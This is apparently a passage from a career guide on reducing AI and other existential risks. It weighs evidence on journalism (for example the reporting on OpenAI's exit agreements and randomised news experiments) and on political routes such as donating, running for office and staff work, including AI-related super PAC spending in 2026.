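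5. Consider an internship, work placement or degree lasting two to 24 months.

People can stop assessing their talents when their best guess no longer changes or when they have used up the time they set aside. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, designed for a Stanford conference on existential risk, asks students to list quick tests they could do over the next few weeks. To test their communication skills, for example, they might write an article and see whether strangers understand it.

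A trial is worth doing if the result could change the decision. Suppose the graduate who scored well on the test now spends four weeks on a reporting project. Such projects go well for 60% of people who would reach the top tenth of journalists and for 30% of everyone else (these figures are also invented). If hers goes well, her chance of reaching the top tenth rises from 27% to 43%, and she should switch to journalism. If it goes badly, her chance falls to 17%, and she should stay with research. On average the trial adds about 0.17 units a year, so within a year it makes up for the four weeks of lost research, in which an average researcher produces 0.15 units.

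Expert opinions can help too, and 80,000 Hours recommends averaging at least five. Averaging improves a forecast more when the experts judge independently. If each opinion has a correlation of 0.3 with performance and the experts' errors are unrelated, the average of five has a correlation of nearly 0.6 with performance. If the opinions have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, that figure is only about 0.36. A newcomer should therefore ask some people outside the field's usual circle.

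Trials show best what the daily work is like and whether someone can do a basic version of it. They are less useful for judging how good a person will become, because a beginner's results partly reflect a lack of practice. 80,000 Hours advises people to compare their rate of improvement with that of others who have similar experience. A trial of a few weeks also can't show whether someone will stay motivated through years of slow or uncertain results.

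None of these correlations come from studies of people doing long-term risk work. The closest evidence is the MATS analysis, where the link between application details and mentors' ratings was equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 among people who had already won a place. The mentors rated a few months of research, not its effect on existential risk.

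## Journalism: cases and experiments

Journalists can reduce risk by revealing what a company or government would prefer to keep private, so that staff, investors and regulators can respond. Sustained coverage can also lead officials to give a problem higher priority and give voters the facts they need to judge a policy. 80,000 Hours' *Journalism*, a career review by someone with experience in the news industry, recommends the job only to people who suit it especially well. 80,000 Hours had trouble finding systematic studies of what journalism achieves, so the review relies mainly on examples of influential stories.

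### From publication to consequence

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing employees. Willison (2024) quotes the key passage on his blog. The exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

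Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents. The technology site Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed some of the papers containing the clause, which made it harder to believe that they hadn't known about it.

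Six days after the first story, news organisations reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company told them that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit paperwork.

Some of this might have happened without Piper. Senior staff were already leaving, and *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left, had refused to sign. Altman also said that staff had been correcting the exit paperwork for about a month, so people who left later might have got better terms anyway. The release of people who had already signed is easier to credit to the reporting. In his first response, Altman only invited worried former employees to contact him, and the general release came after Piper published the documents.

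The story therefore probably freed many former employees to speak, though Kokotajlo, one of the best-known critics, didn't need the release. Whether this reduced the risk from AI depends on what those employees knew and whether anyone acted on it, which is much harder to trace.

An investigation by NBC News in autumn 2025 had less visible results. NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure to the story. Tani doesn't report that OpenAI withdrew any of its threats. The nonprofits already knew about the threats and could have publicised them themselves, though they would have had a smaller audience and less credibility than NBC.

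Opinion writing can influence officials too. In March 2020 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that the public should wear masks against COVID-19, when American health authorities were advising otherwise. The Centers for Disease Control changed its advice in April. Michael Basso, a scientist at the agency who had been pushing for the change, called her criticism the "tipping point". 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the agency might have changed its advice soon anyway, in which case she brought the decision forward by days or weeks.

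A story can have a clear effect without changing policy. Reports about Scott Pruitt's use of public money led him to resign as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, but his successor had similar views. Reporting can also do serious harm. In 2002 the *New York Times* relied heavily on anonymous officials for a story about Iraq's supposed search for bomb parts. Its claims were dubious, but members of the Bush administration cited it in arguing for war. In AI, stories about how impressive new systems are could encourage companies or governments to race.

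### Stories in randomly chosen weeks

The effect of news is usually hard to measure because journalists write about what people already care about. If discussion of immigration rises in the week of an immigration story, the same event may have caused both. King, Schneer and White (2017) solved this problem in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* by choosing the week of publication at random.

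The researchers spent years persuading mostly small American news outlets to take part. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as climate, jobs or abortion, and each planned an article on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then flipped a coin to decide in which week the outlets would publish, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week the outlets carried on as normal. The researchers counted posts on Twitter in both weeks and repeated the procedure 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

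On average, the outlets published about three more articles on the policy area in the chosen week than in the other week. The table shows the estimated effects.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Posts on the broad policy area, first day | 4,442 more (19.4%) |
| Posts on the broad policy area, six days | 13,166 more (10.4%) |
| People posting on the policy area, first day | 3,287 more (23.9%) |
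| Posts on the articles' specific subject, six days | About 570 more |
| Page views on the outlets' sites, six days | About 26,700 more |
| Balance of opinion in the posts | 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position |

The paper's headline figure is a 62.7% increase, but this is six days of extra posts as a percentage of one ordinary day's volume. The effect faded to about zero by the sixth day. It was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and across regions.

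Only about 4% of the extra posts concerned the specific subject of the articles. King and colleagues think many people went on to discuss the wider issue. But there was one extra post for every two extra page views, though the researchers consider the page-view figure an underestimate. Most people who read an article don't post about it, so many of those who joined in may have responded to other people's posts without ever opening an article. The estimate of 13,166 may also be too high.

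A rough confidence interval runs from about zero to twice the estimate, or roughly 26,000 posts. The researchers kept adding experiments until their main results were statistically significant at three sample sizes in a row. They ran simulations to check how often this rule would find an effect where none existed. But stopping when a result becomes significant also tends to produce an estimate that is too high, so the true effect is more likely to be below the estimate than above it.

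None of the topics was AI, and the researchers avoided weeks in which they expected major news. The outlets included left-wing publications such as *The Nation* and Truthout, whose readers may be unusually keen to discuss politics. Several outlets published at once, so the experiment doesn't measure what one reporter achieves alone. Larger outlets may have larger effects. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after one *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, though the researchers picked that story afterwards.

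Most importantly, the experiment measured discussion, which officials can ignore. It shows that even small publications can get more people talking about an issue, which supports the first step of the argument that reporters can influence policy. It doesn't show whether this leads to a law or a change in a company's behaviour.

### Changing knowledge without changing attitudes

Later experiments suggest that readers can learn from the news without changing their political views. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. About 15,000 readers in four experiments saw a copy of its front page. Some saw a true news item, such as a report that crime had fallen, and others saw a false version, such as a report that it had risen. The researchers corrected the false stories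 immediately afterwards.

Of the people who read the true story about crime, 68.5% knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who read the false one. But the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark, and about the same proportion of each supported facial recognition in public places. The same pattern held for unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. The stories still changed knowledge of crime by 23.7 percentage points when they appeared as sponsored content from an unknown website, compared with 33.3 points when they appeared as the site's own news.

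These readers answered questions right after seeing one short item, so the results don't rule out a slower effect from months of coverage. The comparison was also between true and false news, so it doesn't show how much people learn from a true story compared with no story. Still, a reporter who explains what an AI company did shouldn't assume that readers will support regulating it. The 2.3-point shift in the American experiment may likewise mean that people who already agreed with the articles were more likely to speak up.

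A small specialist outlet may find it harder to attract readers than to persuade them. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* finds that people avoid unfamiliar news sources, but those who do read them are influenced about as much as they would be by established ones.

### Jobs, fellowships and specialist outlets

The median American journalist earned $48,370 in 2021, according to government figures cited by 80,000 Hours. About 47,100 people worked as journalists, and the government expected that number to fall by 9% by 2031. It still forecast about 4,900 openings a year, mostly because people leave the profession. In Britain, reported employment rose from 78,000 in 2018 to 96,000 in 2020, though the two countries probably count journalists differently.

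New reporters usually write what their editors assign. They gain more freedom by developing a beat, a subject they know well enough for editors to trust their judgement about what to cover. 80,000 Hours would particularly like to see more credible reporters on science and technology. It doesn't think they need technical training, and says people with relevant technical skills can probably do more good outside journalism.

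The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, funds one route into AI reporting. Its fellows take a ten-week course and then spend nine months in a newsroom. The 2026 programme offers $60,000 to $80,000 to early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 to people with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI, according to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026). After inflation, the lowest stipend roughly equals the median journalist's pay in 2021.

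Candidates for the Tarbell fellowship submit writing samples, then do a timed writing task and interviews (Mediabistro, *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*). Completing every stage takes about four to six hours, far less than for many research fellowships. Figures from other journalism programmes give some idea of the competition. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (2026), which trains reporters in Washington, chose 12 fellows from more than 600 applicants, or at most 2%. Report for America, which places reporters in local newsrooms, had over 1,600 applicants for posts at 73 newsrooms.

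Tarbell has a good record of placing fellows temporarily. *Time* has had four, and Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, NBC News and The Verge have also taken part. This record is weak evidence of their chances of a permanent job, because a newsroom that welcomes a reporter paid by someone else may not have the money to keep them. Applicants could ask Tarbell how many fellows from each year still work in journalism, and who employs them.

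Some specialist outlets hire reporters for this beat. Tarbell's publication, Transformer, began as a newsletter written mostly by its founding editor, Shakeel Hashim, who had worked at *The Economist*. It later became a four-person newsroom with over 11,000 subscribers, and its readership has grown particularly in Washington. It looks for stories that are important and neglected, that would matter more if AI became much more powerful, and that policymakers could act on.

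Its audience is small by the standards of general news. Piper told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that her median Vox story got 15,000 to 20,000 readers, and some got only 2,000. But she thought even 2,000 could be enough if the right person was among them, and that a newsletter that congressional staff read could influence a bill more than a popular article could.

Online video reaches many more people. The most popular video on AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel about AI risk, has millions of views. Someone who would struggle with daily news deadlines might do better in video, since a long one can take months to research, script and edit. But views are a weak measure of success because they don't show what people learned or did afterwards.

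### Signs of fit

80,000 Hours tells would-be journalists to ask whether they write quickly, communicate well, can live on modest pay, and would accept long hours and an uncertain job market. Working on a student newspaper or blog is a useful test. A journalism degree is not necessary, and a master's is rarely worth the money.

Piper's account supports the emphasis on speed. On most days at Vox, she sent her editor about three ideas, interviewed people for the one he chose, and tried to file the story before going home. She published about four stories a week. She had worried beforehand about whether she could write that much, but found that the pace suited her, so people who are nervous about deadlines should try working to them before ruling out journalism.

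She also abandoned a fair number of stories because the facts turned out to be confusing or dull. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, says pitching also wastes effort, because publications reject most pitches and often don't reply. He advises newcomers to start with smaller outlets, get to know editors, and pitch an idea before writing the whole article. Both accounts suggest that persistence matters as much as fluent writing, though both come from people who succeeded.

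Investigative reporters also need a skill that 80,000 Hours' checklist leaves out, which is getting sources to trust them with information the sources could lose a great deal by sharing. Piper's OpenAI story required documents from people with millions of dollars at stake. Reporters who belong to the same social circles as their sources may find this easier, but they also face more conflicts of interest. Bye, a productivity coach who became a Tarbell fellow, publishes her rules in *AI Journalist*. She doesn't report what people say at social events without talking to them first, keeps her coaching conversations confidential, and discloses that her partner works at Google DeepMind.

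80,000 Hours warns that investigative reporters may find it hard to aim for impact, because they look for exciting facts, which may not be the important ones. Most reporters face a version of this problem, since a story rarely changes anything if nobody reads it. Many also have no say over their headlines, even though far more people see the headline than read the article.

### Donors with views on AI

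The reporter who wrote NBC's story about OpenAI was a Tarbell fellow. One of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and appeared in the story as one of OpenAI's critics. NBC disclosed this connection to readers only after OpenAI complained to NBC about it. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to the funding but did not object to the story's facts.

More broadly, critics of Tarbell say that newsrooms are accepting free labour from donors who want the public to worry about AI, and that this biases coverage of a major political dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a similar argument. Many of these critics are allied with AI companies or investors who oppose regulation, but they could still be right.

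Tarbell replies that neither its staff nor its donors choose fellows' stories or angles. Fellows work under their newsrooms' editors, and Tarbell says it selects them for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for their opinions. It publishes its list of funders and, according to its *Fund AI Journalism That Holds Power Accountable*, refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving, another donor, said it is not involved in coverage.

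Transformer is more open about having a point of view. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that funders play no part in editorial decisions. When Hashim started the newsletter, he told readers that he wanted AI regulated and didn't believe in hiding his opinions. Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety research is some evidence that its editors are free to publish work that Coefficient Giving might dislike.

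These safeguards address donors who might interfere in a story, but not donors' influence over how many people cover AI and who those people are. Tarbell's recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, seeks people who are "thinking deeply" about transformative AI, and says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies accountable. Someone who thinks AI will be just another useful technology is less likely to see the notice or feel that it is meant for them. A fellow with complete editorial freedom could still write the kind of story the donors hoped for.

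Researchers could test the charge of bias by comparing fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same beat in the same newsrooms, using raters who don't know who wrote what. Until someone does this, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Tani says that fellows have produced real scoops, and that some of their stories have been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, given how little the public trusts the media. Tani's employer, Semafor, briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

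AI companies also fund journalism. OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024)). In July 2026 OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news through the American Journalism Project (Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026)). This money mostly helps newsrooms use AI, for example by paying for engineers and software, so it gives OpenAI less influence over who reports on the industry. But a newsroom that depends on a company's money and tools has a reason to be careful about offending it.

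A story can be accurate even when donors help pay for it. Future Perfect, the section of Vox where Piper worked, began with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. But readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it, and NBC's late disclosure made an accurate story easier to attack. A fellow can avoid this by giving the editor a list of the programme's donors before starting work, and asking for a disclosure whenever one of them, or a group they fund, appears in a story.

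## Political influence: experiments, elections and government posts

People who want to affect laws more directly than reporters do can work for officials, advise or lobby them, run for office, or donate to candidates. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from the United States.

| Route | How it is supposed to work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant or legislative aide | Drafts laws and rules, briefs decision-makers and helps choose whom they meet | Histories of particular laws; an experiment on access |
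| Policy researcher or advocate | Prepares proposals for officials to use when they are ready to act, and presses them to do so | Histories of particular laws; experiments on lobbying |
| Candidate | If elected, introduces bills and votes on them | Election results and legislators' records |
| Political donor | Helps sympathetic candidates win and gets a hearing from people in office | Experiments on access and persuasion; election results |

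### Whether donors get a hearing

If politicians often meet their donors, this may only be because people give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) dealt with this problem with a randomised experiment.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet formally signed up as cosponsors. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting with the representative or, failing that, a member of staff. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns were willing to attend.

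The email described the visitors as donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents to the other 127. The emails were otherwise identical, and they didn't mention how much the visitors had given or claim that they had supported the representative being contacted. The table shows how senior a person each office made available, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Person who attended | Visitors described as donors | Visitors described as constituents |
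|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 5 of 64 (7.8%) | 3 of 127 (2.4%) |
| Chief of staff or above | 8 (12.5%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| Any senior official | 12 (18.8%) | 7 (5.5%) |
| Anyone at all | 31 (48.4%) | 55 (43.3%) |

If the label made no difference, gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would occur less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain, and the label had no clear effect on whether an office granted a meeting at all. (One sentence in the paper gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares of offices that granted a meeting, but its results table shows that these are the shares that didn't.)

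The experiment is fairly encouraging for a donor of ordinary means. Kalla and Broockman point out in a summary of the work that the visitors weren't wealthy or well known to the offices. Someone who has given $50 to a campaign could honestly describe themselves as a donor too. But these visitors came in groups, through an organisation with about 3.5 million members, so one person writing alone might have less success. Even a group like this would need to make seven or eight requests to get one extra meeting with a senior official.

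Meetings also don't guarantee results. Only nine of the 191 representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether access leads to influence. The proportion was the same in both groups, and several of the nine had never replied to CREDO. The experiment also can't show why the label worked. Staff may have hoped for future donations, or assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the bill.

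### Whether campaigns change votes

Donors also hope to help good candidates win, mostly by paying for advertising and other contact with voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on whether this works. Most compared people a campaign had contacted by mail, phone or a visit with similar people it had not contacted. The table gives the average change in support for the campaign's side, in percentage points.

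| Kind of contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of voting | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence is one in 175. Kalla and Broockman ran nine experiments with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door, and found an average effect of zero. They think most voters in a general election choose by party and have already heard the arguments they care about. Early contact can change minds, but the effect wears off before people vote.

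In a primary, voters choose between candidates from the same party, so party labels don't help them and campaigns have more room to persuade. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects of campaigning in primaries as clear, but the average effect comes from only seven estimates and its confidence interval includes zero. The evidence on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, is much stronger.

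Suppose a donor gives $3,500 and the campaign spends it all on mail, which we assume for illustration costs $1 per voter. Late in a general election, the donation would change about four votes. In a primary, it would change nearly 160 votes at the average estimate, though the true number could be zero. Giving in primaries is therefore usually the better choice for a donor who wants to affect who wins.

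There are exceptions. Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual methods of choosing whom to visit (Kalla and Broockman 2017, in a brief on the research). Candidates who knocked on doors themselves also had some of the largest effects, at 21 points in a general election and 42 in a primary. But both estimates are very imprecise, and a candidate has time to visit only a limited number of homes.

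The research doesn't cover everything money can buy. It leaves out efforts to get existing supporters to vote and the effects of a candidate changing position or getting better press coverage, and it includes few studies of television and online advertising.

### Limits on giving

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces limits on donations in federal elections. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election. The limit was $5,000 a year for an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which can pass money on to candidates, $44,300 a year for a national party committee, and $10,000 a year for state, district and local party committees combined. Super PACs can accept unlimited sums.

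The candidate limit applied until election day on 3 November 2026, and the others last until the end of the year (Political Law Briefing (2025)). The FEC adjusts the candidate limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new one is due in 2027.

Foreign nationals may not give or spend money on any federal, state or local election in the United States, directly or through someone else. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* page adds that they may not take part in another person's or organisation's decisions about election spending. This affects people at international nonprofits as well as individual donors. Green card holders are exempt. Other foreign nationals can sometimes volunteer. The FEC allowed a foreign student to volunteer for a presidential campaign in 1987, but had earlier stopped a foreign artist from donating his services to a Senate fundraising effort.

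### Carrick Flynn's primary in Oregon

Carrick Flynn, who had written about AI policy with Bostrom and Dafoe, ran for Congress in 2022 in a new Oregon district. His first priority was preventing pandemics. He had never held office, and he lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Salinas won 26,101 votes (36.8%) and Flynn 13,052 (18.4%), according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*.

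Most of the money behind Flynn came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried financed several months before FTX collapsed. It spent $11.4 million on the race, a record for one PAC's support of a candidate in a House primary. This sum seems to include nearly $940,000 spent opposing Salinas. A second super PAC, Justice Unites Us, spent $846,000. Voters learned only after the primary that its money also came from Protect Our Future, as Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) reported. By April, Justice Unites Us alone had spent more than Salinas had raised since the previous year (OPB, 2022).

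Flynn and his supporters spent about $14 million in total. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put this at more than $1,200 per vote, but it was about $1,070 based on the final count.

The money may have hurt Flynn. His opponents attacked his backers for promoting an unknown candidate with less government experience than four women in the race, and Bankman-Fried's role dominated the headlines (OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022)). Flynn also had weaknesses that advertising couldn't fix. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he alienated environmentalists, an important group in the party.

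On the other hand, the candidate was a newcomer hardly anyone in the district knew, and he came second. Without the advertising he might have won far fewer votes. The $14 million wasn't enough to elect him in this district, but the result doesn't show whether the money gained or lost him votes.

### The 2026 contests over AI

Four years later, donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent far more. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, supports a single light federal framework in place of state AI laws. Its main donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network has a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican arm called American Mission.

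Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by the group's Public First Action, according to records examined for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). So AI companies, or people enriched by them, were major donors on both sides.

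Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state, and make sure that their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion.

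One attack advertisement claimed that groups funded by Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate, although people associated with effective altruism had donated to Bores. Two years after his conviction, Bankman-Fried was still a liability for candidates with such donors.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted (Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026)). Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million for him, as much as nearly 4,300 individual donors could legally have given him for the primary. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to help Lasher. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher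 Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts total super PAC spending at $27 million, but that figure may be incomplete, since these three sums add up to $33 million.

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole election cycle, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. When NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported the results, 41 of the group's 48 candidates had won and two races were still undecided.

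The table shows some of the contests. Several of the smaller sums come from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays figures from TechCrunch.

| Candidate and contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic House primary, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her from Public First | Won |
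| Melissa Bean, Democratic House primary, Illinois | Over $1 million for her from Leading the Future | Won |
| Alex Bores, Democratic House primary, New York | $15 million for him from Public First; $8 million against him from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee that backed him | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican for Senate, South Carolina | $4.1 to $4.8 million for her from Leading the Future and a linked group | Lost |
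| Aaron Flint, Republican for House, Montana | Over $500,000 for him from Leading the Future | Lost |

Wiener had written one of the country's most sweeping state AI laws, in California. Manny Rutinel, who had done the same in Colorado, also won a House seat with Public First's help.

Both networks put most of their direct spending on candidates into primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. Leading the Future considered primaries a better use of money, which fits the field experiments. The Intercept's explanation is that the networks held back once they saw how unpopular data centres and AI had become.

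### Why the results don't isolate the effect of money

Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one on Bores, and he still lost. But Lasher also had Bloomberg's money and endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman. The attacks on Bores may even have helped him, since spending by AI groups raised his profile as an advocate of regulation. Measuring either side's effect would require knowing how the primary would have gone without that side's money.

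Win rates are just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future won 85% of its contests and Public First 59%, but Leading the Future funded many candidates in safe seats. To use invented odds, suppose 41 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other seven had a 30% chance. About 85% of the 48 would then have won even if the money had done nothing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports, citing WIRED, that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost.

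National politics also affected the November results. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but Democrats made large gains across the country that day. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the result as a rejection of the AI industry. Two thirds of voters did tell an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But Graham could have lost because his party was unpopular, even if an AI company's president had not helped pay for his campaign.

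If a donation raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, an experiment would need about 390 races with the donation and 390 without it to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The House has only 435 seats, and few of them are close, so the better studies randomise voters instead of elections.

A victory also doesn't guarantee the policy that donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Some advertisements didn't mention AI. The one for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, described him as a Trump conservative and mentioned technology investment, so his supporters weren't necessarily voting for the network's AI policy.

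Money may have its largest effect on politicians who never face an attack. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from regulating AI. If it succeeded, some legislators were too afraid to write bills they would otherwise have written, and election results wouldn't show this. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the network's money.

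Donors who want new federal AI safety laws also have to win over many more politicians than donors who want to prevent them. A bill has to pass the House and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto it. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these points.

### The odds of reaching office

Eight people ran in the Democratic primary that Bores lost and nine in the one that Flynn lost, so the average candidate had roughly a one in eight or one in nine chance. These odds are more useful to a would-be candidate than the ratio of Congress's 535 voting members to American adults, about one to 500,000, because hardly any adults run. Neither primary included a sitting member of Congress, which is unusual. House members who seek re-election win more than 90% of the time in most years.

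State legislatures are easier to enter, with about 7,400 seats in total. Roughly half of the members of Congress served in one first, as Salinas, Lasher, Wiener and Rutinel all did. But most state legislators never reach Congress. Suppose 70 new members enter Congress at an election, half of them from state legislatures, and a fifth of state seats change hands. Then about 35 of the nearly 1,500 departing state legislators, or between 2 and 3%, move up to Congress. Someone with a one in three chance of winning a state seat would then have less than a 1% chance of reaching Congress this way. These figures are rough, and someone unusually good at politics can expect better odds.

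However, a seat in a state legislature can be valuable in itself. Bores, Wiener and Rutinel wrote AI laws as state legislators. A person considering this route will probably stay at the state level, so they should ask whether they would be content there. They should also consider where they live. Flynn's opponents could portray him as a stranger funded by a billionaire, which is harder to do to someone who has spent years on local problems.

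### Aides, civil servants and policy researchers

People can help write a law without winning an election. The CREDO experiment gives an idea of how much members of Congress rely on their staff. A representative attended only eight of the 86 meetings that offices granted, and staff handled the rest. In more than half of the 86, the most senior person present was a legislative assistant, a local district director or someone lower. An aide who understands AI can therefore affect which proposals a representative hears about, but the experiment didn't follow what staff did with the information.

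The Nunn–Lugar programme is a well-documented case of a researcher and Senate aides influencing policy. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Ashton Carter, a physicist then at Harvard, worked on a study of what could happen to its nuclear weapons. That November he briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then worked on legislation with three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs. The Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8, and Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons. Over the next two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads.

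Nunn already wanted to act, and a proposal he had made with Representative Les Aspin had failed only weeks before, so Carter and the aides can't take credit for the whole programme. They contributed a convincing analysis and a workable text, which were ready when senators were willing to listen. Many other researchers prepare good proposals that politicians are never ready to consider, and historians seldom write about them.

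Work inside the executive branch can produce faster results, but they may not last. Ben Buchanan, an academic who became the White House's special adviser on AI, had a leading part in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nunn–Lugar was harder to undo because Congress passed it with support from both parties.

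In a New Hampshire field experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan found that emails from an advocacy group's supporters substantially affected how state legislators voted on a smoking bill. This is more encouraging for advocates than the CREDO experiment, which measured cosponsorship and found that few representatives changed their position. But a New Hampshire state legislator represents only a few thousand people and probably gets much less mail than a member of Congress. An ordinary supporter may have more influence there, and sending an email is free.

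### Fellows whom donors pay

Two fellowships help people with technical knowledge enter American government. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, has placed several dozen people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks to work on AI, biosecurity and other new technologies. Some fellows stay on, including Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and remained as an adviser.

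Placements show that offices want this help, at least when someone else pays for it. As with the research fellowships, they don't show what difference the programmes made. A fellowship can still be a sensible trial for someone who knows the subject but not the institution. Employers described this gap to MATS.

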